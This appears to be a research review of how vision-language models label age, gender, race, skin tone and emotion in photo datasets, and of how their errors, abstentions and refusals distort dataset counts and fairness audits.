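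When a group is very rare, even a low false-positive rate is enough to make the count badly wrong. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find documented pregnancies in police crash reports, notes that when about one case in a thousand is genuine, false positives outnumber true cases unless the false-positive rate is extremely low. The same problem affects the figure of 0.55% for users labelled negative in PicPersona-TOD. GPT-4o could have produced that whole figure by mislabelling one in 180 neutral or positive faces, even if the data contained no negative ones.

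### Why the likeliest answer exaggerates majorities

Suppose 100 photographs show people who could be adults or children, and the VLM gives each one a 60% probability of "adult" and 40% of "child". If the probabilities are right, about 60 of these people are adults. A developer who records the most likely label for each photograph gets 100 adults and no children.

Recording the most likely answer is still the best way to label individuals, because it gets about 60 of the 100 people right. Random sampling would keep the totals about right, but only about 52 labels would be correct (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A developer who needs only the totals can add up the probabilities instead, a method that *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) lists as "Probabilistic Classify & Count".

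In *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022) found this exaggeration in real data when they inferred the race of 1.6 million US-based scientific authors from their names. In the 2010 US census, 693,023 people had the surname Lee. Of these, 43.8% were Asian, 37.3% White, 16.9% Black and 2.0% Hispanic. Giving every Lee the most likely label would count them all as Asian, including about 117,000 Black people. Across all the scientific authors, giving each person a single label produced fewer Black and more White authors than adding up the probabilities did.

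Adding up probabilities works only if they are calibrated for the collection being counted, meaning that about 60% of the people in it with a 60% probability of being adults are adults. The census figures for Lee describe the whole US population, and the mix among scientists may be different. A VLM's probabilities are riskier because nothing guarantees that they match real frequencies.

### How unequal errors invent associations

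Suppose half of the women and half of the men in a dataset are smiling. The VLM detects 95% of women's smiles and 80% of men's. It also labels 10% of the unsmiling women and 5% of the unsmiling men as smiling. The dataset then reports:

women: 50% × 95% + 50% × 10% = 52.5% smiling

men: 50% × 80% + 50% × 5% = 42.5% smiling

The labels show a gap of 10 percentage points where none exists. Labelling errors alone produce this stereotypical bias, even though the VLM's overall accuracy is 90%, and collecting more photographs won't reduce it. The errors could also reverse a real difference. If 55% of the men were smiling, the dataset would report 46.3%, still well below the 52.5% it reports for the women.

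When error rates are the same for both groups, labelling errors shrink real differences between them. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men smile, and the VLM has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% for both. It will label 58% of women and 42% of men as smiling, so the real gap of 20 points becomes 16. In general, the measured gap equals the real gap multiplied by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which is 0.8 here.

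Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group's figure with that group's own error rates when the rates differ between groups. This gives (52.5 − 10) / (95 − 10) = 50% for women and (42.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 50% for men, which removes the false gap. Correcting both groups with the average rates, a hit rate of 87.5% and a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, would instead give 56.3% for women and 43.8% for men, widening the false gap from 10 points to 12.5.

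Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined this mistake when an AI judge marks the answers of two AI models and a researcher corrects both scores with one set of error rates. On biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both scores with the shared error rates produced a comparison that favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

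Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied AI labelling to news and protest images in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*. They found that ignoring labelling errors can substantially bias later analyses and invalidate their confidence intervals, even when the labelling system is highly accurate.

### People the model does not label

Abstention can skew a dataset even when every label is correct. Suppose the VLM abstains on 30% of photographs of seniors and 5% of all others, and the developer drops the unlabelled photographs. If the dataset started with 100 photographs of seniors and 900 of other people, 70 and 855 remain, so the share of seniors falls from 10% to 7.6%.

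A stricter confidence threshold produces fewer wrong labels but drops more people. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, using about 17 million US mortgage applications and inferring each applicant's race from the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Requiring a probability above 50% left 6.5% of applicants without a label, and raising the threshold to 90% left 63% without one. Some groups are easier to identify than others, so the people who remain are not a random sample. In Kozlowski and colleagues' data, a 90% threshold keeps everyone called Washington, a surname that is 91.6% Black, and drops everyone called Lee.

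In PicPersona-TOD, leaving out the 16.47% with no reported gender would put the share of women at 42.9%, which would be correct only if labels were missing equally often for women and men. Edwards and colleagues deal with missing HIV tests by giving more weight to participants who resemble those who refused, for instance in age and education. For photographs, a more direct method would be to have people label a random sample of those the model did not label, since its failure suggests that they differ from the rest.

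### When wrong group labels hide unfairness

To check whether a system works equally well for women and men, an auditor needs to know each person's gender. If a VLM assigns the gender labels, it will put some people in the wrong group, which usually makes the system's results for the two groups look more similar than they are.

Suppose a shopping assistant serves 90% of men and 80% of women well. The groups are equally large, and the VLM swaps the gender of a random 20% of people. Of those labelled as men, 80% are men and 20% are women, so the assistant serves 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88% of them well. For those labelled as women, the figure is 82%. The true gap of 10 points looks like 6. For a random swap rate e and two equal groups:

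measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for groups of any size. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β, where α and β are the shares of wrongly placed people in the two labelled groups. The gap shrinks most when one group is small. If seniors are 10% of users and the VLM swaps 20% of labels at random, about 69% of the people labelled as seniors are not seniors, and a true gap of 10 points is measured as 2.8.

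These formulas assume that, within each true group, mislabelled people are served as well on average as correctly labelled people. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) use a similar assumption in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* and find that, for two equal groups and a fixed number of errors, the measured gap is closest to the truth when all the errors fall on one group. A true gap of 10 points is measured as 7.1 if the VLM mislabels 40% of women and no men, but as 6 if it mislabels 20% of each. In the first case, however, the dataset would appear to contain 30% women instead of 50%, so a labelling model that is better for measuring unfairness can be worse for counting people.

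#### Errors related to the outcome

Labelling errors can exaggerate the gap between groups when the same feature affects both the group label and the outcome. Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A bank approves every loan in the rich neighbourhood and none in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. An auditor who guesses each person's group from the majority in their neighbourhood finds approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of the true 40.

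In photographs, clothing could have the same effect. Suppose a system serves people in blazers best, and the VLM treats a blazer as evidence that someone is a man. The system serves 60 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men well. The VLM mislabels 20 women in blazers, all well served, and 20 men without blazers, all badly served. The system then serves 40 of the 100 people labelled as women well, and 70 of the 100 labelled as men. The audit shows men ahead by 30 points, when women are really ahead by 10. The VLM mislabels 20% of people, the same share as in the shopping example, but those errors were random and only shrank the gap.

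Overall accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a set of group labels will reveal unfairness. Awasthi and colleagues trained seven gender classifiers on Adult, a dataset of US census records, and used each to audit the same income-prediction model. The model's true gap between women and men was 11.5 points. The classifiers were all between 82.7% and 84.5% accurate, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points, and the least accurate classifier gave the closest estimate.

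Using probabilities instead of fixed labels helps in some cases. In the neighbourhood example, counting each person in the rich neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B gives the true gap of 40 points. Chen and colleagues prove that this works when people who look the same to the labelling model have the same outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to. This condition failed in the mortgage data, where fixed labels overstated the racial gaps and probabilities understated them.

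#### Correcting the measured gap

If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, an auditor can estimate the shrinkage factor from a small sample with reference labels and divide the measured gap by it. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on footballers, inferring from their names whether they were English or German. The true gap averaged 14 points. With reference labels for 250 players, the correction reduced the average error in the measured gap from 8.3 points to 4.6. On the Adult data, where the errors were related to the outcome, the uncorrected figure was more accurate.

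*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes estimating each group's share separately among people with good and with bad outcomes, then calculating the gap from those shares. In the blazer example, 40 of the 110 well-served people carry the label "woman". The VLM labels two thirds of the well-served women correctly and mislabels none of the well-served men, so the Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true number, 60. The auditor must collect separate error rates for each outcome to do this. Awasthi and colleagues prove that unless the true group and outcome are both known for some people, no set of group labels can guarantee a meaningful estimate of the gap.

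#### Training a system to be fair to the wrong groups

Developers also use group labels during training, for example to make a system approve women and men equally often. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) calculated a limit on how unfair such a system can be to the true groups in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*. If the system meets its target exactly on the labelled groups, and the errors leave a group's size unchanged, its approval rate for the true group can miss the target by at most the share of that group's members who are mislabelled. The bound holds even if the errors are related to the outcome, but it is loose. With 20% of women mislabelled, women's approval rate could be up to 20 points below the overall rate.

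Wang and colleagues also assigned 10% to 50% of people to a random wrong group in the Adult data and in a set of 30,000 credit card records. The trained models still met the fairness targets on the labelled groups, but their violations on the true groups grew. Their accuracy hardly changed, so a developer with only the VLM's labels would see no sign of a problem.

Wrong labels can do more damage than missing ones. *FairSplit* (2026) tested a fairness method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Without the method, the classifier's rate of positive predictions differed between groups by 52.8 points. With 10% of the group labels flipped at random, the method reduced the difference to 28.3 points, but with 30% flipped the difference was 53.1. When the researchers removed 30% of the labels instead, the method still reduced the difference to 28.0. This is a reason to let a VLM answer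 "unclear" rather than make it guess, although the researchers removed labels at random and a VLM's abstentions probably wouldn't be random.

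## Tests of gender, age and race labels against known answers

The error rates in the last section were mostly hypothetical. Researchers measure real ones by comparing a VLM's answers with reference labels. VLMs usually label gender well, but they are much less reliable on race and on the ages of older people. Some models give nearly everyone the same skin tone.

### Gender and age in Casual Conversations

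Elobaid's test is especially useful because it shows how often each model gave each answer and how often the answer was right. Elobaid tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3n, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal. The images came from both versions of Casual Conversations, Meta's collection of videos of people talking to the camera. For the reference labels, participants reported their own age and gender, and annotators judged skin tone. Elobaid used 120 images per group and told the models to choose "male" or "female", estimate age between 15 and 80, and rate skin tone from 1 to 6.

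On the first version, the models gave the right gender for 95.4% to 98.8% of people. Gemini, Qwen and Phi were three to five percentage points more accurate on men than on women. This is weak evidence of bias, because Gemini's five-point gap comes from about seven mistakes on women and one on a man.

On the second version, three of the models scored 94.4% to 97.5%, but Phi fell to 48.8%, no better than chance. Both the photographs and the prompt had changed, with the new prompt also asking for the person's nationality, and either change could have caused the drop. A developer who had tested Phi only on the first version would have expected about one error in twenty. They might not notice the problem from the totals either, because random labels on equal numbers of women and men still produce a roughly even split.

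Age was harder for all four models. Even with five years' leeway, overall accuracy on the first version ranged from 32.5% (Phi) to 54.2% (Gemini). For people over 70, it ranged from 8.3% (Qwen) to 40.2% (Gemini).

### How an even spread of ages comes out short of old people

The sample from the first version has six age groups of equal size, so each makes up 16.7% of the people. Qwen's answers give a very different distribution:

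| Age group | True share | Share by Qwen's labels | Accuracy within five years | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 16.7% | 9.9% | 60.8% | 30 (49% of the group) |
| 30–39 | 16.7% | 36.2% | 66.7% | 30 (68%) |
| 40–49 | 16.7% | 21.8% | 42.5% | 45 (38%) |
| 50–59 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 45 (50%) |
| 60–69 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 24.2% | 60 (38%) |
| 70 and over | 16.7% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 60 (65%) |

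Half of the people in this collection are 50 or older, but Qwen labelled only 32% of the people as being in that age range. A developer who saw only the labels would wrongly conclude that the collection had too few older people and might look for more.

Much of the distortion arises because Qwen often answers with one of a few round ages. It labelled about half of the people under 30 as exactly 30. The five-year rule counts that label as correct for anyone aged 25 or more, but everyone under 30 who received it moves into the next age group. Qwen also labelled about two thirds of the over-70s as 60. These mislabelled people make up about 11% of the sample and more than half of everyone Qwen placed in the 60–69 group. That group's share looks roughly right only because they replaced people whom Qwen had moved out of it.

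The better models also labelled most people aged 70 or over as younger. Gemma's labels put 6.5% of the sample in that group, and Gemini's put 4.3%. Gemini's most common estimate for people in the group was 67, which counts as correct within five years for someone of 71 but places them in the wrong age group. A model can therefore score well on accuracy within five years and still get the sizes of the age groups wrong. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with a specialised age estimator, which had an average error of 2.94 years but wrongly rejected 21.4% of eligible people when the eligibility age was 60. The average error was measured against declared birth dates, which may be false.

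Qwen's count of people aged 70 or over would be hard to correct afterwards. Qwen gave only about 15 of the 720 people that label, so it can have labelled at most about 15 of the 120 who really were 70 or over correctly. With a hit rate that low, the Rogan-Gladen correction would be unreliable.

### Skin tone and prediction collapse

Elobaid used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types from very light to very dark, and counted answers within one type of the reference as correct. Some tolerance is reasonable, because even trained dermatologists agree only moderately on these types. But it also means that a model can score well without using the photograph.

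On the second version of Casual Conversations, Qwen answered "3" for the skin type of 99.8% of people. That answer counted as correct only for people of types 2, 3 and 4, so its overall accuracy was 50.0%. A program that always printed "3" would get the same score. Phi's most common answer was type 3 on the first version (70.4% of answers) and type 4 on the second (76.2%). If a developer used Phi's labels to compare two photo collections, the people in the second would appear to have darker skin whether or not they did.

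Gemini was far more accurate, at 90.4% on the first version and 87.8% on the second, but it never answered "1" on either. Its 78.3% accuracy on the lightest-skinned people in the first version comes entirely from people it labelled as type 2.

### Newer models and children

Larger and newer models make smaller errors on age, but they are still least accurate for young children and old people. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, tested 12 VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,100 images from eight datasets. Most of these datasets give recorded ages, but APPA-REAL gives the age people appear to be. Averaged over the datasets, the VLMs' errors ranged from 4.32 years for Gemini 3 Flash to 6.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The best VLMs were off by less than three years for people aged 20 to 34, but by five to ten years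 for children under five and people over 65. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because infants and old people are rare in the models' training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

The VLMs for which Ren and colleagues report these errors labelled 16% to 29% of people under 18 as adults, and 1.4% to 3.5% of adults as minors. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 104 minors, too few to rank the models with much confidence. For example, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 19.2% of minors as adults, which at that sample size has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 28%.

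These errors partly cancel in a count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show minors. At its error rates, Gemini 3 Flash would label about 9% of the photographs as showing minors, close to the true 10%. But it would miss about 19 of the minors and mislabel about 13 adults as minors. A developer who only describes the dataset could accept these errors, but a filter meant to remove minors would leave about 19 of them in.

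Popular specialised tools are also unreliable for estimating children's ages. Ren and colleagues found that DeepFace, an open-source face analysis package, labelled 99% of minors as adults. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) measured DeepFace's average error for children aged 16 and under at 18.67 years on APPA-REAL and 20.17 years on another dataset, FairFace-Africa.

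*VLAgeBench* (Sajib, Morol and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, the model that labelled PicPersona-TOD, on FG-NET, a set of 1,002 photographs of 82 people aged 0 to 69 with recorded ages. Its average error was 3.73 years, and its guesses were on average 3.27 years too low, so guessing too young accounted for about 94% of the total error. On UTKFace, a larger dataset with ages up to 116, its guesses were on average only 1.36 years too low. If GPT-4o also underestimated ages in PicPersona-TOD, that could help explain why the dataset has so many "children". But many FG-NET photographs are old and low-resolution, so the 3.27-year underestimate may not apply to modern Flickr portraits.

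PicPersona-TOD used age groups instead of ages in years, and it isn't clear how much this reduces accuracy. Ren and colleagues tested four specialised classifiers that sort people into eight or nine age groups, and found an average error of 15 years. They attribute this mainly to the breadth of the groups, which seems doubtful. If a model put everyone in the right one of eight equal groups between 0 and 100, and we took the middle of the group as the person's age, the average error would be only about three years. Most of the 15 years must come from choosing the wrong group or from other weaknesses of these classifiers. No VLM in the test had to choose from a list of age groups.

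### Cropping and gender in FairFace

FairFace, the collection behind FairFaceGPT, has roughly equal numbers of faces from seven racial groups. Its labels give perceived race, which annotators judged from the photographs. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) used a subset of about 2,000 images, with equal numbers of women and men in each group. It compared ordinary VLMs, which write an answer one token at a time from left to right, with diffusion VLMs, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens over several steps.

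They showed each face in a tight crop and in a looser one that kept some of the surroundings. The crop made a large difference to gender labels. Because the subset is half women and every diffusion model's answer was usable, we can also work out what share of women each model's labels would report:

| Model | Women / men correct, tight crop | Reported share of women | Women / men correct, loose crop | Reported share of women |
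|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMaDA-MixCoT (diffusion) | 68.5% / 91.9% | 38% | 94.0% / 93.9% | 50% |
| LLaDA-V (diffusion) | 73.1% / 94.0% | 40% | 97.0% / 94.5% | 51% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA (diffusion) | 90.4% / 80.2% | 55% | 97.6% / 93.9% | 52% |
| LaViDa-Dream (diffusion) | 96.7% / 83.2% | 57% | 98.0% / 92.2% | 53% |
| Dream-VL (diffusion) | 92.8% / 95.4% | 49% | 97.3% / 97.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (ordinary) | 94.7% / 91.5% | 52% | 98.4% / 95.4% | 52% |

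With tight crops, the same evenly split photographs would appear to contain between 38% and 57% women, depending on the model. With looser crops, the range narrows to between 50% and 53%. Developers who crop images to the face before labelling them, perhaps for privacy, could create a gender skew that would not have appeared if they had labelled the original photographs.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas suggest that diffusion models capture too little about women's faces and need the context to compensate. That fits the results for MMaDA-MixCoT and LLaDA-V, but the two LaViDa models made most of their mistakes on men. Diffusion alone doesn't explain the errors either, because Dream-VL is a diffusion model and did about as well as the non-diffusion models. The looser crop probably adds hair and clothing. If so, part of the improvement comes from how people dress and wear their hair. Labels that depend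 on these cues will be least accurate for women with short hair and men with long hair, and an average over 2,000 faces can hide that.

### Race labels in FairFace

Race labels were much less accurate than gender labels. With the looser crop, the best model, InternVL2.5, matched the annotators on 69.3% of faces, and MMaDA-MixCoT on only 23.8%. Random guessing among the seven options would match on 14.3%. Accuracy also varied widely by race. InternVL2.5 was right on more than 90% of East Asian and Black faces, but on 53.5% of Latino Hispanic faces and 41.6% of Southeast Asian faces.

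These errors can greatly change a dataset's apparent make-up. With tight crops, LaViDa-Dream gave the label "East Asian" to 98% of East Asian faces, 84% of Southeast Asian, 63% of Latino Hispanic, 44% of Middle Eastern, 40% of Indian, 34% of White and 11% of Black faces. Since the seven groups are equally large, it would label about 53% of the collection East Asian, when the true share is 14%.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because human viewers also find it hard to separate groups such as Southeast Asian and East Asian by appearance. Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue that this ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. LaViDa-LLaDA shares LaViDa-Dream's image encoder and training procedure but uses a different language model, and it tended to mislabel people as Indian or White instead. If the annotations alone were at fault, both models should err in the same direction. This is a good argument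 that the models add errors of their own, but it doesn't establish what share of the total is theirs.

Cropping can also shift the racial mix of the labels. A looser crop, which includes more of the surroundings, raised every model's overall accuracy. But while the VLM LLaVA's accuracy rose from 24.3% to 51.8% on Latino Hispanic faces, it fell from 79.6% to 62.0% on White faces.

The length of the answer options may also matter. In a separate test on hard questions about bird species, Atabuzzaman and Thomas varied the length of the answers. LaViDa-LLaDA was right 97.7% of the time when the correct answer was longer than the others and 6.4% of the time when it was shorter. Length probably doesn't explain the race errors, since "Latino Hispanic" and "Southeast Asian" are among the longest names on the list and the models chose them too rarely. But giving such a model the options "man" and "woman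 or feminine-presenting person" would needlessly risk skewing its gender labels.

### Refusals and missing answers

In Elobaid's image tests, no model refused or returned an unusable answer. The prompts asked for one value per attribute and gave no option to decline. Sajib and colleagues went further and told models to give their "best guess" if they could not estimate an age. Such prompts produce complete datasets, but only by making models guess when they are uncertain.

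VLMs refuse more often when the question is open-ended. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, showed six VLMs pictures of people from five racial groups and asked questions such as what positive qualities the model observed in the person. Four of the models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. If a labelling model refused at Qwen2-VL's rates and the developer dropped the refused images, a collection split equally between Asian and Black people would become 43% Asian and 57% Black.

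These rates may not apply to labelling. The questions were more sensitive than a request for an age group, and an image generator made the pictures, so "Asian" refers to what the researchers asked the generator to produce. With only ten pictures per group, something else about the pictures could also have affected the rates. However, Liao and colleagues repeated the test with ten real FairFace photographs per group and report that the gap between groups persisted.

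Whether a model refuses also depends on the purpose of the request. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports high refusal rates on earlier bias benchmarks in tests with models such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models never refused when the photograph only showed who the user was and the prompt asked for something else, such as a story. A system that adapts to a user's photograph may therefore get no refusals, even from a model that declines to describe the person in it.

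Refusals and "unknown" answers can bias a dataset in different directions. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested this with names instead of photographs, using voters whose details were on record. The Black voters whom Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to label had a mean age of 47.5, while those it labelled "unknown" had a mean age of 55.0. Dropping everyone Claude left unlabelled biased an age estimate by 4.39 years, compared with 0.25 years for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The result may not hold for photographs, but it is a reason to record why each label is missing.

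Refusals may also be hard to reproduce. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked a GPT model to alter photographs of people and repeated each request five times under identical conditions. The model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. If refusals of labelling requests vary in the same way, two runs over the same dataset could leave different people unlabelled.

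### Other photographs and other people

A model's errors on a benchmark may differ from its errors on other photographs. The people in Casual Conversations face a camera and know that someone is filming them, while user photographs include sunglasses, group shots and travellers at the far end of a platform. Results can fail to carry over even between two versions of the same collection, where Phi's performance collapsed.

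Celebrity photographs are a particular problem because VLMs sometimes recognise the person and answer from memory instead of judging the face, as *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) found. Gemma 3 labelled a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32 as age 50, which is close to his age when the model's training data ended. The researchers measured the effect by comparing VLMs with MiVOLO, a specialised age estimator that has probably seen few celebrities. Gemini 3 Flash's estimates differed from MiVOLO's by 1.45 years more on celebrities it could name than on a random sample of celebrity photographs. For Gemma 4, the increase was 0.27 years.

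Three of the eight datasets that Ren and colleagues used consist of celebrities, and those three supplied 600 of the 1,100 images. Recognising celebrities doesn't seem to have made Gemini 3 Flash more accurate, since its errors average 4.8 years on those datasets and 4.0 on the other five. A model could still misjudge an ordinary user's age by mistaking them for someone famous. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that this happens, because the errors of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 on non-celebrities form two separate clusters, one far from the true age, but they have not confirmed the cause.

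Checking labels on a sample of the new collection, as Girrbach and colleagues did for LAION-400M, avoids these problems, but the human labels need checking too. Hrynenko and colleagues also checked 50 images with disputed age-group labels and found that the VLMs, not the human annotator, were right on 32 of them.

Separate results for gender and race can also hide errors that affect a combination of the two. Atabuzzaman and Thomas balanced their images across all 14 combinations but report accuracy separately by gender and by race, so a model could do badly on Southeast Asian women without the published figures showing it. Elobaid gives combined figures only for another task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. On that task, Gemini was right 80.1% of the time for Asian women and 94.5% for both Black women and White men. Gender or age labels could have gaps of that size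 that these tests don't measure.

None of the tests of gender labels here gives results for transgender or non-binary people. The tests by Elobaid and by Atabuzzaman and Thomas allowed only "male" and "female" as answers and scored only those two groups. A model limited to those answers will label none of an app's users non-binary, even if 2% are. The high scores on Casual Conversations mean that appearance matches self-reported gender for most of the women and men in those videos, but they can't be used to predict how a model would label a trans woman whom strangers often take for a man.

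## Tests of emotion and formality labels

Emotion and formality labels are harder to check than age or gender labels, because people's expressions may not match their feelings and dress codes vary. VLMs usually recognise happy and neutral faces, but often miss fear, disgust and contempt. In one test, GPT-4o recognised posed fear far more often in Black faces than in Asian ones.

### What a face can show about a feeling

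Psychologists disagree about how closely facial expressions follow emotions. One view, which *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* traces back to Charles Darwin, is that people everywhere share a few basic emotions, each with its own recognisable expression.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged this view in 2019 after reviewing more than 1,000 published findings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives the figure as 30%.

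A scowl is therefore a poor test for anger. Suppose 80 of 1,000 people in a photo collection are angry, and 20 of them scowl, as do 46 (5%) of the other 920. A VLM that labelled every scowling person, and no one else, "angry" would label 66 people angry. That total is fairly close to 80, but 46 of the 66 labels would be wrong, and the VLM would miss 60 of the 80 angry people.

Even professional actors don't use one standard expression for each emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotion categories. The actors portrayed only three of these (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability. Viewers also judged the same face differently once they knew the scenario.

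There is also evidence that cultures share facial expressions, and some of it comes from more natural behaviour than the posed stills that *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* criticises in the early studies. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate what the expressions meant. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these ratings and found 28 distinct dimensions. Some of them work at Hume AI, which sells software for analysing expressions.

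According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, fear, anger, surprise, joy, sadness and disgust have a facial expression, jealousy and regret appear to have no distinctive one, and pride and shame show in the body.

On either view, a label can reasonably mean "looks happy to most viewers". Taking it to mean "is happy" is much riskier, especially for user photographs, because people often smile for the camera.

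### Accuracy on standard expression datasets

*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) tested VLMs on AffectNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into seven expressions and "neutral". GPT-4o matched the reference label on 49.0% of images, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 49.9% and the open model LLaVA-NeXT on 38.8%. For comparison, VLMs reached about 96% on gender in FairFace. The wording of the question made a small difference, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 46.5% when asked about the person's "emotion" and 48.7% when asked about their "facial expression".

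In a larger test, reported in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 20 VLMs 11,072 images from AffectNet and three other collections. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score, 61.6%. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models. For fear, F1 combines the share of fearful faces that the model labels "fear" with the share of its "fear" labels that are correct, and is high only if both shares are high.

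| Reference label | Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 82 | 86 | 74 | 16 |
| Surprise | 63 | 54 | 57 | 3 |
| Neutral | 62 | 61 | 57 | 36 |
| Sadness | 60 | 64 | 53 | 3 |
| Anger | 49 | 51 | 49 | 3 |
| Fear | 43 | 3 | 22 | 4 |
| Disgust | 42 | 36 | 16 | 1 |
| Contempt | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models do badly on some emotions because these are rare in their training data. That is plausible, but annotators may also disagree more about contempt than about a broad smile. Gemini scored 43 on fear and LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored 3 on the same faces, so the images can't be the only problem for that emotion.

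#### Models that answer "neutral"

GPT-5's results show prediction collapse, in which a model overuses one label. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 and GPT-4o tended to answer "neutral" when an image was blurry, and that both scored about 23% overall. On AffectNet, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 12.7% and an average F1 of 3.0. If there were eight equally common labels, always answering "neutral" would give an accuracy of 12.5% and an average F1 of 2.8.

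Blur alone is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-4o scored 49% on AffectNet in the 2024 study. On RAF-DB, another of the four collections, Zhang and colleagues measured 22.9% for GPT-4o, but *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) lists 75.8% for the older GPT-4V. Something in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, such as the prompt or the way they sent the images, probably contributed. A developer could trigger the same collapse without noticing, since a collection full of neutral faces doesn't look suspicious. GPT-4o also labelled PicPersona-TOD, so the large "neutral" share there could reflect calm faces or the model's default answer.

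Other tests found a milder version of the same pattern. In *Refusal as Silence* (2024), GPT-4V recognised happy and neutral faces better than angry, fearful or sad ones. *An Evaluation of a Visual Question Answering Strategy* (2025) found that open models rarely identified disgust and fear in RAF-DB. Some models replied that they couldn't answer or that the image was too blurry. If a developer's software converts such replies to "neutral", the labels won't distinguish abstentions from faces the model judged to be neutral.

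Models can also favour positive labels. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition* (2025) found this on datasets about the emotion of a whole picture, not a face. The finding is still relevant to PicPersona-TOD because its prompt was for the sentiment of the image.

Subtle expressions are probably harder for vision-language models to label. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 AffectNet images. Averaged over seven labels, GPT-4o recognised the emotion in 56% of the faces with visible teeth and 45% of the others. The teeth themselves may not explain the gap, since people who show their teeth may also make stronger expressions. But the result suggests that a half smile is harder to label than a broad grin.

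### How the question changes the result

Researchers can get much better emotion labels from the same models by changing how they ask for them. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) introduced 2,500 computer-generated portraits, each rated by four psychology experts for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. It found that VLMs on average did not reliably beat random guessing. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) retested this finding with 11 open VLMs.

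They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' scores) / (average squared difference if their scores were paired at random)

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, two experts scored only 0.20 on average across all 40 emotions. They scored 0.47 on the five emotions they agreed about most, which included elation, anger and surprise.

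When the VLMs wrote out lists of emotions and intensities, they averaged 0.43 on those five. Hallmen and colleagues then asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion and recorded the probability of "yes". The average rose to 0.55, and all 11 models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. About half of the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from using probabilities. Recording only "yes" or "no" lowered the average to 0.36, below the average for the written lists.

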